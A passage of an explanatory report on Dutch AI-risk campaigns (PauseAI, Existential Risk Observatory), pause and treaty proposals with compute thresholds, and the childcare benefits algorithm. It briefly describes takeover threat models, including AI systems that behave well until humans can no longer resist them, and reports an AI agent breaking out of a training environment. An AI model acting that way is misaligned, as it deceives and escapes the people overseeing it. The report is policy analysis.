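The evaluation group METR measures how long a task an AI can complete, in hours of work for a human expert. TakeOverBench originally set 100% on this benchmark at an AI that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks. A commenter from METR objected that eight hours was not enough for a takeover and that METR's working lower bound was 40, then described that figure as an initial guess at a warning threshold. One of the developers conceded that eight hours was somewhat arbitrary, and by 29 January the site had switched to 40. This lowered the score of an AI that could manage four-hour tasks from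 50% to 10%. The developers deserve credit for correcting the scale within a week, but a politician could have drawn very different conclusions from the chart before and after the change.

### Which catastrophe?

Barten told Fleming in 2024 that surprisingly little research connected specific threats to levels of AI capability. The Observatory is now working on this with the Future of Life Institute and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their *Solving the Right Problem* aims to collect all existing threat models, which are accounts of the steps by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and the ways researchers have classified them.

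These accounts differ widely. Bostrom and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describe an AI that improves itself and then takes over. In others, people lose control gradually. Barten gave Fleming the example of a society in which AI systems work as chief executives, politicians and journalists. The systems seem to behave well until circumstances change, and by then humans can no longer resist them. A limit on the largest training runs might prevent the takeover Bostrom describes but do little to prevent the outcome in Barten's example. In *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, Existential Risk Observatory complains that researchers often talk past each other because they don't say which catastrophe they have in mind, and that policymakers are even more confused.

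The team registered its protocol in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit the results. It searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and asked experts to point out anything it had missed. In the spring of 2026 it was still reviewing the literature. It plans to work towards agreement among researchers on the main assumptions, and then to ask which policies and technical methods would help against each threat.

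According to the summary of the selection rules, documents must propose or substantially develop a threat model or a way of classifying threat models. The summary has no category for work arguing that a proposed route to catastrophe would fail. Unless the later stages include such critics, the project may produce a consensus among people who already accept the danger, much like the panel at Pakhuis de Zwijger.

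## How PauseAI began and how it organises protest

The Observatory tried to convince people who already had influence. PauseAI started with people who had none, standing outside office buildings with placards.

### A database engineer takes a break

Joep Meindertsma ran Ontola, a software firm in Utrecht that tries to give people more control over their data. He had also co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving citizens in political decisions. He spent several years reading about AI safety before he acted on it, according to *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with him. He started PauseAI in May 2023, two months after the open letter that inspired its name, and put his job on hold.

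In *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023), Meindertsma said there was a real chance of someone inventing a superintelligent machine "in the next couple of months". His greatest concrete fear, which does not depend on superintelligence, was that AI would learn to find zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. On the podcast he put the price of one such flaw at about $100,000. If AI cut that to a few cents, he argued, attackers would have the advantage, because defenders need weeks on average to repair their systems.

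No superintelligent machine appeared in the next couple of months. In November 2023 Meindertsma told van Heezik that an AI capable of ending humanity might exist within a year, and that year also passed without one. Both times he described a possibility, so he was not strictly wrong, but a campaign that keeps mentioning dates this close becomes easy to dismiss when they pass.

### Seven people in Brussels

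On 23 May 2023 PauseAI protested for just over an hour outside the Microsoft Innovation Center in Brussels. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems (PauseAI, 2023). The protesters wanted governments, and the EU in particular, to organise a summit on AI risks and to pause AI development until society was prepared.

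The press release, in Dutch and English, claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of superhuman AI ending humanity. It asked readers if they would board a plane whose engineers were that worried. It argued that governments have to impose the pause because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. The movement wanted a summit because a country that stops alone has the same problem.

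Meindertsma had told a journalist in Brussels that this would probably be the first anti-AI protest in the world. By his count seven people came, though the figure in the web address of Politico's story is five. They talked to the journalist about AI safety for half an hour, and Politico called them a "rag-tag group" in its headline. Meindertsma thought this was very fair, since they were not professional protesters. The coverage was also well worth an hour's work, because many EU officials read Politico.

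PauseAI's own list of protests includes two, at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that began a few days before the one in Brussels. The list marks some other protests as "not officially PauseAI", but not these two.

By the middle of June the movement had nearly 300 members. Meindertsma was still asking for one government to organise a summit, although Britain had announced one a week earlier. PauseAI thus got the easier of its two demands within weeks, but a handful of people in Brussels are unlikely to have had much influence on Britain's decision.

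### The June 2023 petition

PauseAI talked openly about extinction at its protests, but Meindertsma tried a broader message in the petition "Politiek, neem controle over AI". The organisers presented it to the House of Representatives on 13 June 2023 and explained it in the newspaper de Volkskrant the same day. Just under 600 well-known Dutch people had signed by then, according to Dommering (2023). They included the essayist Bas Heijne and the journalist Sander Schimmelpenninck.

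Meindertsma was not the public face of the petition. Dommering and Security Management's *Petitie Nederland moet voortouw nemen in EU bij regulering AI* both credit it to Kees Verhoeven, a former member of parliament for D66, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the VVD. Both parties were in government at the time, so the petition looked like a warning from political insiders. It would probably have been received less well under a protest movement's name.

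The demands were moderate as well. The organisers wanted European rules for AI before the end of the year, with the Netherlands taking the lead. They also wanted every ministry to work out where AI would fundamentally affect its field, and the country to build up more scientific knowledge of the subject. Verhoeven and Thiessen argued that if policymakers had known in the early years of the internet what they know now, they would have done much more about market power, privacy violations, cyber threats and disinformation. Security Management's summary of the demands does not include a pause.

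Meindertsma had played down extinction after his first draft to attract more signers, but the text still mentioned it. Van Heezik called the result a kind of Dutch compromise.

The compromise persuaded writers and former politicians, but not the digital rights groups Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, even though the text was now largely about the issues they work on. Van Heezik attributed this to an allergy to existential risk among such organisations, where Roel Dobbe's suspicion of the subject is common. If that is right, cutting the passage on extinction further might not have helped, because the groups may have objected to the people they would be associated with as much as to the wording.

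The softer text also made the signatures less useful to PauseAI. Egbert Dommering, an emeritus professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, opened an article for lawyers with the petition and called its headline desperate. He then discussed copyright, privacy, free speech and competition, and mentioned the fear that a robot will take over from thinking humans only as a superstition. A reader could evidently take the petition as a general call for regulation, and many of the 600 may have signed it as one, so their names are not evidence of support for a pause.

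EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act that December, within the petition's deadline. They would very likely have done so without the petition, because the European Commission had already proposed the law in 2021.

### London, The Hague and Bletchley

In its first months PauseAI was most active in London. Protesters went to Parliament Square on 8 June and to the government's Office for AI on 29 June, where PauseAI (2023) urged prime minister Rishi Sunak to take the lead on a pause. In July they protested twice outside the Foreign Office and called on the United Nations Security Council to halt the largest training runs worldwide. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group working mainly on Australia, advertised these protests to its supporters. The group had only 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank at the end of June.

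PauseAI held its first protest in its home country on 11 August 2023, at the Wijnhaven in The Hague. Campaign for AI Safety reported that the activists gave speeches, handed out flyers and talked to local residents. They called on the government to prioritise reducing the risks of AI. The protest was held for an hour on a Friday afternoon during the summer recess, so few members of parliament can have seen it. That year the Existential Risk Observatory hosted an evening at which Meindertsma explained how to become an activist. Pakhuis de Zwijger mentioned in its announcement that the newspaper NRC had written about him the month before.

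PauseAI and its partners planned protests for 21 October in seven places in six countries, again including The Hague. The call to take part, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, argued that neither money nor intellectual support can replace turning up in person, because a crowd shows concern in a way people understand instinctively.

Eleven days later PauseAI went to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its demands had hardened since Brussels, and PauseAI (2023) now wanted an "immediate and indefinite pause" on the most advanced AI research and a ban on creating superintelligence. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had already called a pause premature. PauseAI also made a smaller request of the AI companies, which was that if they were scared of the technology but locked in a race, they say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.

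Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described a wet day, high metal fences and tens of police on foot, bicycles and horses. She could not get close enough to the park to see the grass. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, told her that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to adulthood and didn't think that was on track to happen.

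Neither the protest nor the Observatory's talks of the evening before got inside the fence, but the protest did get into New Scientist.

### Thirteen countries in one day

Meindertsma says a small protest can matter because journalists cover it, people share the coverage on social media, and more people start to talk about the subject. By April 2024 he recognised that the first protests had been news because nobody else was doing anything like them, and that journalists had almost completely ignored several of the later ones. The largest had drawn perhaps 20 people, many of them software engineers. He said the movement was now putting more effort into recruiting and into volunteers' own projects, such as making videos.

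Journalists took notice again on 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, when supporters protested in thirteen countries. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), an article in TIME, reports that about 20 people stood outside the technology ministry in London and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". A protest that small would not normally get an article in TIME. Protesting in many countries on the same day was an easy way for a movement with few people in any one place to look international.

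The London protesters had mixed reasons for coming. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for her work fall sharply since ChatGPT came out, but she mainly feared more dangerous future systems. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, said in his speech that AI companies had shown they could not be trusted by how they treated workers and took other people's work. This supports Meindertsma's view that people who fear extinction tend to care about present harms too. It is not evidence of whether people who care about present harms are willing to join a movement against extinction, which the digital rights groups had decided for themselves in 2023.

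### Volunteers, chapters and a foundation

PauseAI developed on Discord, a chat service where anyone can join a server. In PauseAI's call to join the DeepMind protest, the organisers described themselves as "a group of volunteers, AI (safety) researchers and engineers" without ties to any company. Anyone can propose and organise a protest, with help from the central group and a code of conduct to follow. This costs almost nothing, so a movement without an office could appear in San Francisco, London, New York and Melbourne within a month of starting.

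It could not easily receive grants this way, however. *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, a thread on the Discord server, set out the case for a legal body that could take in money, hire people and give the movement a proper governance structure. The Netherlands was the obvious place because the person proposing it lived there and Greenpeace has its headquarters there.

Stichting PauseAI followed in February 2024 as a public-benefit organisation (ANBI), which lets Dutch donors deduct their gifts from tax. The foundation has an address in Zeist, near Utrecht. Its three board members are Meindertsma, Barten, who also directs the Observatory, and the treasurer, Michiel van den Ingh. Under Dutch law, a *stichting* has a board but no members, so the movement's volunteers have no formal vote on who runs it.

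The foundation can hire staff, and it plans to give volunteers small grants for events and videos. By early 2026, Maxime Fournes was its chief executive and the movement was active in more than 14 countries. PauseAI says its Discord server is still by far its most active community, with about 100 messages a day.

National groups have their own leaders. Joseph Miller runs PauseAI UK, and Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded PauseAI US. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, so the Dutch foundation does not direct it. Outsiders often miss this distinction, which became a problem in 2026.

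### The split with Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, favoured civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly to make a political point. PauseAI rejects this. "I kicked them out", Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which concentrated on OpenAI in San Francisco.

Reichstadter had long experience of this kind of action. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 he was in jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI. A month earlier, someone from Stop AI's legal defence team had served Sam Altman with a subpoena while Altman was on stage in a San Francisco theatre. The incident made national headlines in the United States.

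Stop AI thus got the attention that Meindertsma had seen PauseAI losing. But in November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place, after callers warned the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Around the same time, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

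Most people who block a doorway never threaten anybody, so it would be unfair to treat this as the natural result of civil disobedience. Still, PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking gives it a clear rule to point to when a member starts arguing for exceptions, and it can remove that person early. The ban also suits an organisation that wants meetings with politicians. But it means PauseAI has to get attention through large numbers of protesters, which it did not have in 2024.

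### Amsterdam, Brussels and London, 2025 to 2026

On 13 December 2025, about 25 people protested in Amsterdam against ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced AI chips. PauseAI (2025) wanted ASML and the Dutch government to cut off any customer unless it committed to a moratorium on superintelligence, submitted to independent checks and required the same of its own business customers.

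This demand suited a Dutch protest better than the one made in The Hague in 2023, because the Dutch government can do little about a laboratory in San Francisco but already decides, through export licences, who may buy these machines. The turnout was less impressive. The Amsterdam protest drew about as many people as London's had in May 2024, although it took place more than two and a half years after Meindertsma started the movement nearby.

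Things went better in Brussels, where Stuart Russell and Fournes addressed members of the European Parliament in late February 2026 and about 100 people demonstrated outside afterwards. The politicians' replies were friendly. Ondřej Kolář thanked Fournes for sharing his worries, and Saskia Bricmont said political momentum was gathering towards a moratorium. These remarks come from PauseAI's own report, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, and the organisers had every reason to choose the warmest ones. PauseAI's leaders also recall Bricmont asking for more public support. That may be the most useful thing anyone told them that day, because a politician who already agrees needs voters who care rather than another expert.

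Russell told the meeting that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues had found far less agreement among experts in their report the same month.

A few days later, on 28 February, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, much as PauseAI had asked at Bletchley. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an outside report by Transformer, also put the peak at about 300. It noted that this was tiny for a London protest, but far more than had come to a PauseAI protest the summer before.

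PauseAI called the protest the largest ever to focus specifically on AI. It worked on the event with another campaign, Pull the Plug, and other grassroots groups took part. As with the petition, PauseAI reached more people by joining with others, but this time it kept the demand for a pause.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Reporters soon found that he had been on PauseAI's Discord server, where he had written in December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act".

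PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that the man had never been a member. According to PauseAI, he had joined its server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. That is very few for a server with 100 messages a day. He had also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

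Elmore, who was on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when it happened, said her group vets its volunteers and the suspect had used a global server separate from the channels where PauseAI US organises. This was a reasonable defence of the American group, but it shifted the question of vetting to the international movement and its Dutch foundation. An open server lets a movement grow without money but also admits people nobody has vetted.

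The more serious criticism was about the message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, accepted that Elmore never advocates violence. But she argued that apocalyptic rhetoric can still radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose. Somebody who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop them.

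PauseAI's own analysis is a good answer to that conclusion. Since Brussels, it has argued that the danger comes from a race between companies and between countries, which no participant can leave on its own. Hurting one chief executive would not end that race, and it would make the treaty PauseAI wants harder to get. But this argument needs more explanation than the sign Elmore held up in a 2024 documentary, which read "humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI".

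Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and extreme behaviour. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The suspect had found two groups that told people to act peacefully, but neither kept him involved. One case cannot show whether a protest movement makes more people dangerous than it diverts from violence.

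### Money and the rest of 2026

Despite its growth, PauseAI was close to running out of money in 2026, when its leaders said their funds would last only until October. It had operated on less than $600,000 over its first three years. Its largest funder, as of April, was the Future of Life Institute.

The grants from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz that year gave PauseAI Global about $1.5 million, two and a half times its total funding until then. The money should let the foundation pay more people to do work that volunteers had done in their evenings. It also makes the movement dependent on very few donors, some of them closely connected. PauseAI says it wants to show politicians that ordinary voters care about AI risk, and it would be more convincing if more of its money came from those voters.

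In September 2026, seven months after the London march, AI companies stepped up their calls for a slowdown. PauseAI had been asking them to speak out since Bletchley, but there is no sign that its protests were the reason. The slowdown these companies want may also differ from the pause PauseAI has in mind.

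## What the campaigners propose: a pause and a conditional treaty

PauseAI wants governments to stop the largest training runs now and allow them again only when somebody can guarantee that the result is safe. The Existential Risk Observatory would let the runs continue under inspection and stop them if inspectors found the risk unacceptable.

The two organisations' positions were closer in July 2023, when Barten and Meindertsma argued jointly in TIME for a pause. The Observatory outlined its own treaty sixteen months later, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) worked out the details in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

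### What PauseAI would stop

The proposal that PauseAI (2024) published on 9 October 2024 covers general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A system falls under it if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network
- more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training
- expected abilities beyond those of GPT-4

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt. The test of expected abilities would cover a small model that turned out to be unusually capable, but regulators would have to apply it before the model existed. PauseAI concedes that this may be hard to enforce.

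PauseAI wants an international agency to make the decisions, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve each deployment, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities. It would also have to approve new training runs for models above a much lower size limit, and PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example. A model that small runs on an ordinary laptop, so at that limit the agency would be licensing university projects as well as OpenAI's.

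PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign the treaty. It also thinks individual countries should pause immediately, above all the United States, and cites polls showing majority support there. It does not expect any country to keep up a pause alone for long.

The pause would end when developers could guarantee safety and when strong democratic control was in place. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and holds that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. The pause could therefore become a permanent ban. The proposal sets no standard of proof for the safety guarantee. PauseAI also warns against relying fully on tests of the model, the obvious way to provide such a guarantee.

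GPT-4 is also an outdated reference point, because companies have long since built more powerful models. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", without naming a specific model.

### How to measure a training run

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. A compute threshold is the number of these operations a developer may use to train a model before special rules apply. It refers to the total number of operations, not the speed of the computer.

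Developers train a language model on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

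6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model has only a fifth of the parameters in PauseAI's size test, but the run exceeds its compute threshold. PauseAI would forbid it.

A data centre operator could reach the same figure without seeing the model. With 10,000 rented chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. The operator knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, which makes compute attractive to regulators.

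They disagree about where to set the limit. Scholefield and colleagues collected thresholds from laws and from treaty proposals, including those by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, and by Robert Trager and others.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who proposed or adopted it | Does the example run exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Yes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | Yes |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others | Yes |
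| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU AI Act | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order; California's SB-1047 | No |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. PauseAI would stop training at the level where the EU AI Act only imposes extra duties. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so PauseAI's rule would prevent anyone from training GPT-4 again.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

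Barten presented the treaty in TIME in November 2024 as an answer to people who thought the danger was remote. He quoted Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, who compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Barten replied that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might lead to AGI within a few months of training. Governments would then have no time to negotiate, he argued, so they should agree in advance on what would trigger a pause. He took the idea from "if-then commitments", which take effect if AI systems show specified dangerous capabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in *Science*.

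A sceptic can accept such a treaty more easily than a pause, because it imposes relatively little burden if the danger never appears. Developers above the threshold would still face inspections from the start.

Scholefield and colleagues don't choose a number for the threshold. They would leave that to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to count compute, and could add other measures. Above the threshold, the treaty would require three kinds of audit:

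- **Model audits.** Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. They would also try to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming.
- **Security audits.** Accredited private firms could check whether intruders might steal the model or its code. A thief with a copy could strip out its safety filters.
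- **Governance audits.** Private firms could also examine how the developer manages risk and whether it has a "safety culture". The term comes from the nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors interview staff as well as reading documents.

If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the treaty countries would have to make sure development of the model paused. The TIME article focused on loss of control, but the 2025 version also covers misuse and other malfunctions. Ideally, the treaty would apply to military models too.

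The proposal is weakest when test results are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be "convinced" a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But in their next sentence, the duty to pause begins when the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk. Many models could fall between these two standards, because testing is immature and small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

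Institutes could ask developers for a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators' target for new reactors is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for losing control of an AI system.

The network of institutes also has a political problem. Each institute may get the necessary access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its verdict. American and Chinese officials would in effect each judge their own country's models. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The American institute does not focus on loss of control, the danger that prompted the treaty.

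### Enforcement and the position of ASML

Both designs work only if governments can track chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs records and financial intelligence the most feasible methods, followed by remote monitoring of data centres and their energy use, and then inspections. Chips that report their location or detect forbidden work come last, because they need more research and might require owners to replace existing hardware. Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. PauseAI would add inspections of chip factories and incentives for whistleblowers.

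The Netherlands matters here because of ASML, a company in Veldhoven that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print circuits onto silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which allows finer patterns than older machines can print. Chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan use them to make the processors on which companies train AI. A country that wants to make such chips efficiently and in large numbers needs ASML until somebody else builds a comparable machine.

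The Dutch government already uses this position. It has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence, and in 2023 it extended the licence requirement to some older types of machine. At a protest in December 2025, PauseAI asked the government to attach AI safety conditions to sales everywhere. PauseAI's 2024 proposal also includes limits on lithography as a long-term measure, in case ordinary computers become powerful enough to train a superintelligence.

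If ASML refused to sell new machines, it would do almost nothing to stop AI development this month, because the refusal would not affect chips already in data centres, and factories could keep using the machines they have, at least for a while. The same machines also print processors for phones and laptops, so a general refusal would hurt many industries unrelated to advanced AI. The United States would also have a say, because the machines contain American technology.

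ASML could be more useful for enforcing a treaty that the large powers had already accepted. It has few customers for these machines and knows where it installed them, so it could give inspectors a good list of factories to watch. The Dutch government could offer this help in negotiations, which would be more credible than threatening to cut off the world's chipmakers on its own. In parliament, the Volt MP Laurens Dassen has called for a non-proliferation treaty and for chip verification.

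### Would the agreements hold?

A country or company that keeps training AI while others stop may gain a commercial or military advantage. London Futurists' podcast interview *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* starts from this incentive, which is also PauseAI's reason for wanting a global agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he would support a verifiable global pause that included China, but opposes the United States stopping alone. He called the chances "very low" but added that "we should try", as International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports.

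The Observatory would require fewer countries at the start. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* names the United States and China as the minimum. Scholefield and colleagues add that countries might join for access to trade or a share of AI's benefits. They cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they covered trade or finance, or had enforcement mechanisms. However, their list of provisions contains no penalty for a government that ignores a safety institute. Trade restrictions would also work better on small countries than on the United States and China, whose defection matters most.

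A national pause would be quicker. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already require its companies to slow down, with little preparation. A slowdown could allow time for negotiations while American companies were ahead, but would become harder to justify as Chinese companies caught up.

The largest training runs are difficult to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but it is harder to tell what a data centre is being used for. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, presents a stricter treaty and acknowledges that harmless AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous work. A satellite can find a building full of chips, but operators can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Telling these uses apart would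 require inspectors or reliable monitoring inside the chips, and Scholefield and colleagues rank these as the less feasible methods.

Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If the model in the earlier example needed only half the compute, its training run would use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would no longer exceed PauseAI's threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes revise the limit, and cite a suggestion that regulators do so as often as every couple of months. Repeatedly lowering the limit would subject more developers to inspections, including some who could not afford them.

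PauseAI suggests a more drastic remedy, which is to limit the publication of training algorithms and other efficiency improvements by means similar to those governments use against illegal pornography. This would address the cause of the problem, but governments would have to censor ordinary computer science, and a company could still use its own unpublished methods.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed to a further weakness. Most rules were based on the assumption that AI improves mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning instead to "reasoning", where a model uses more compute while answering. OpenAI's own figures support much of this. They show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though pretraining has improved again since, as Mowshowitz (2026)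 notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It linked the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. A threshold that counts only pretraining would miss most of the progress made in these later stages. The Observatory's treaty could include them, because it leaves the method of counting open.

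Either plan would also concentrate power. PauseAI's agency would decide who may build the most capable technology in the world, and the companies with the best existing models would keep them during a pause. PauseAI replies that a superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control, so it demands democratic control even over a safe one. Some other proposals would let only a joint international laboratory go beyond a certain threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reject that exemption, so no institution would have a monopoly under their treaty, but the institutes would still have great influence, and most of them belong to rich countries.

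### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders made a proposal closer to the Observatory's treaty than to PauseAI's pause. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits and promise not to cross them until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed basing these limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the company's latest models are below 0.8.

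Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Observatory's proposed treaty also leaves its threshold open, but it names the inspectors and makes governments responsible for a stop.

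Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a training environment. They said this came at "a real competitive cost", which is much the same argument that PauseAI made outside Microsoft's office in 2023. But they disagree with PauseAI about the value of the race itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

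A limit based on perplexity would not become outdated when algorithms grow more efficient, as a compute limit would, because perplexity measures the result of pretraining. But outsiders can estimate compute from chips and electricity, whereas OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of training. Governments could use compute to find large training runs and other measures to judge the models, roughly as the Observatory's treaty would.

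Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan argued that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

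Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. Kaplan's post does include outside evaluators working within the companies, which OpenAI's two essays left out. These evaluators could warn the public about a dangerous model. Under the Observatory's treaty, a safety institute's verdict would require a government to stop the model's development.

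## How the childcare benefits scandal shaped Dutch AI politics

When campaigners asked Dutch politicians for a pause or a treaty, the politicians already knew of a government algorithm that had gone badly wrong. In the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded sums that many of them could not pay. A self-learning algorithm picked some of these parents for checks, but people often exaggerate its role in the scandal.

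### Small errors and full repayment

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The share ranges from a third for families on high incomes to 96% for some on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so families get money quickly, but before anyone has checked the claim. A criminal group exploited this by registering people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. The case strengthened a campaign against fraud that had begun in 2011.

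Parents who had made a small mistake then faced enormous bills. The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parents had paid their own contribution late or only in part. A hypothetical family that had received €12,000 but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share might have to repay the full €12,000. Poorer families often faced the largest bills because they had received more in benefits.

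If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without investigating, so the parent could not repay in instalments. The anti-fraud operation had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, so officials had a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

Officials used several methods to choose which families to check. A special team looked for childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organised fraud, then examined the parents connected to them. Some officials searched by nationality. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The tax authority also used a computer model.

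### How the risk-classification model worked

The Dutch data protection authority inspected the tax authority's systems and questioned its staff. According to its report of July 2020, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the tax authority used the model from 2013, in these steps:

1. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect, and kept adding new examples.
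2. The model compared each new application or change with those examples, using several dozen indicators. One was the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.
3. It combined the indicators into a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. The highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers. One employee said these were the top 100. The tax authority also described a rule of checking everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.
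5. A caseworker reviewed the application and could ask the parent for documents, but could not see which indicators had produced the score.
6. The tax authority could hold back payment until the caseworker approved the application.

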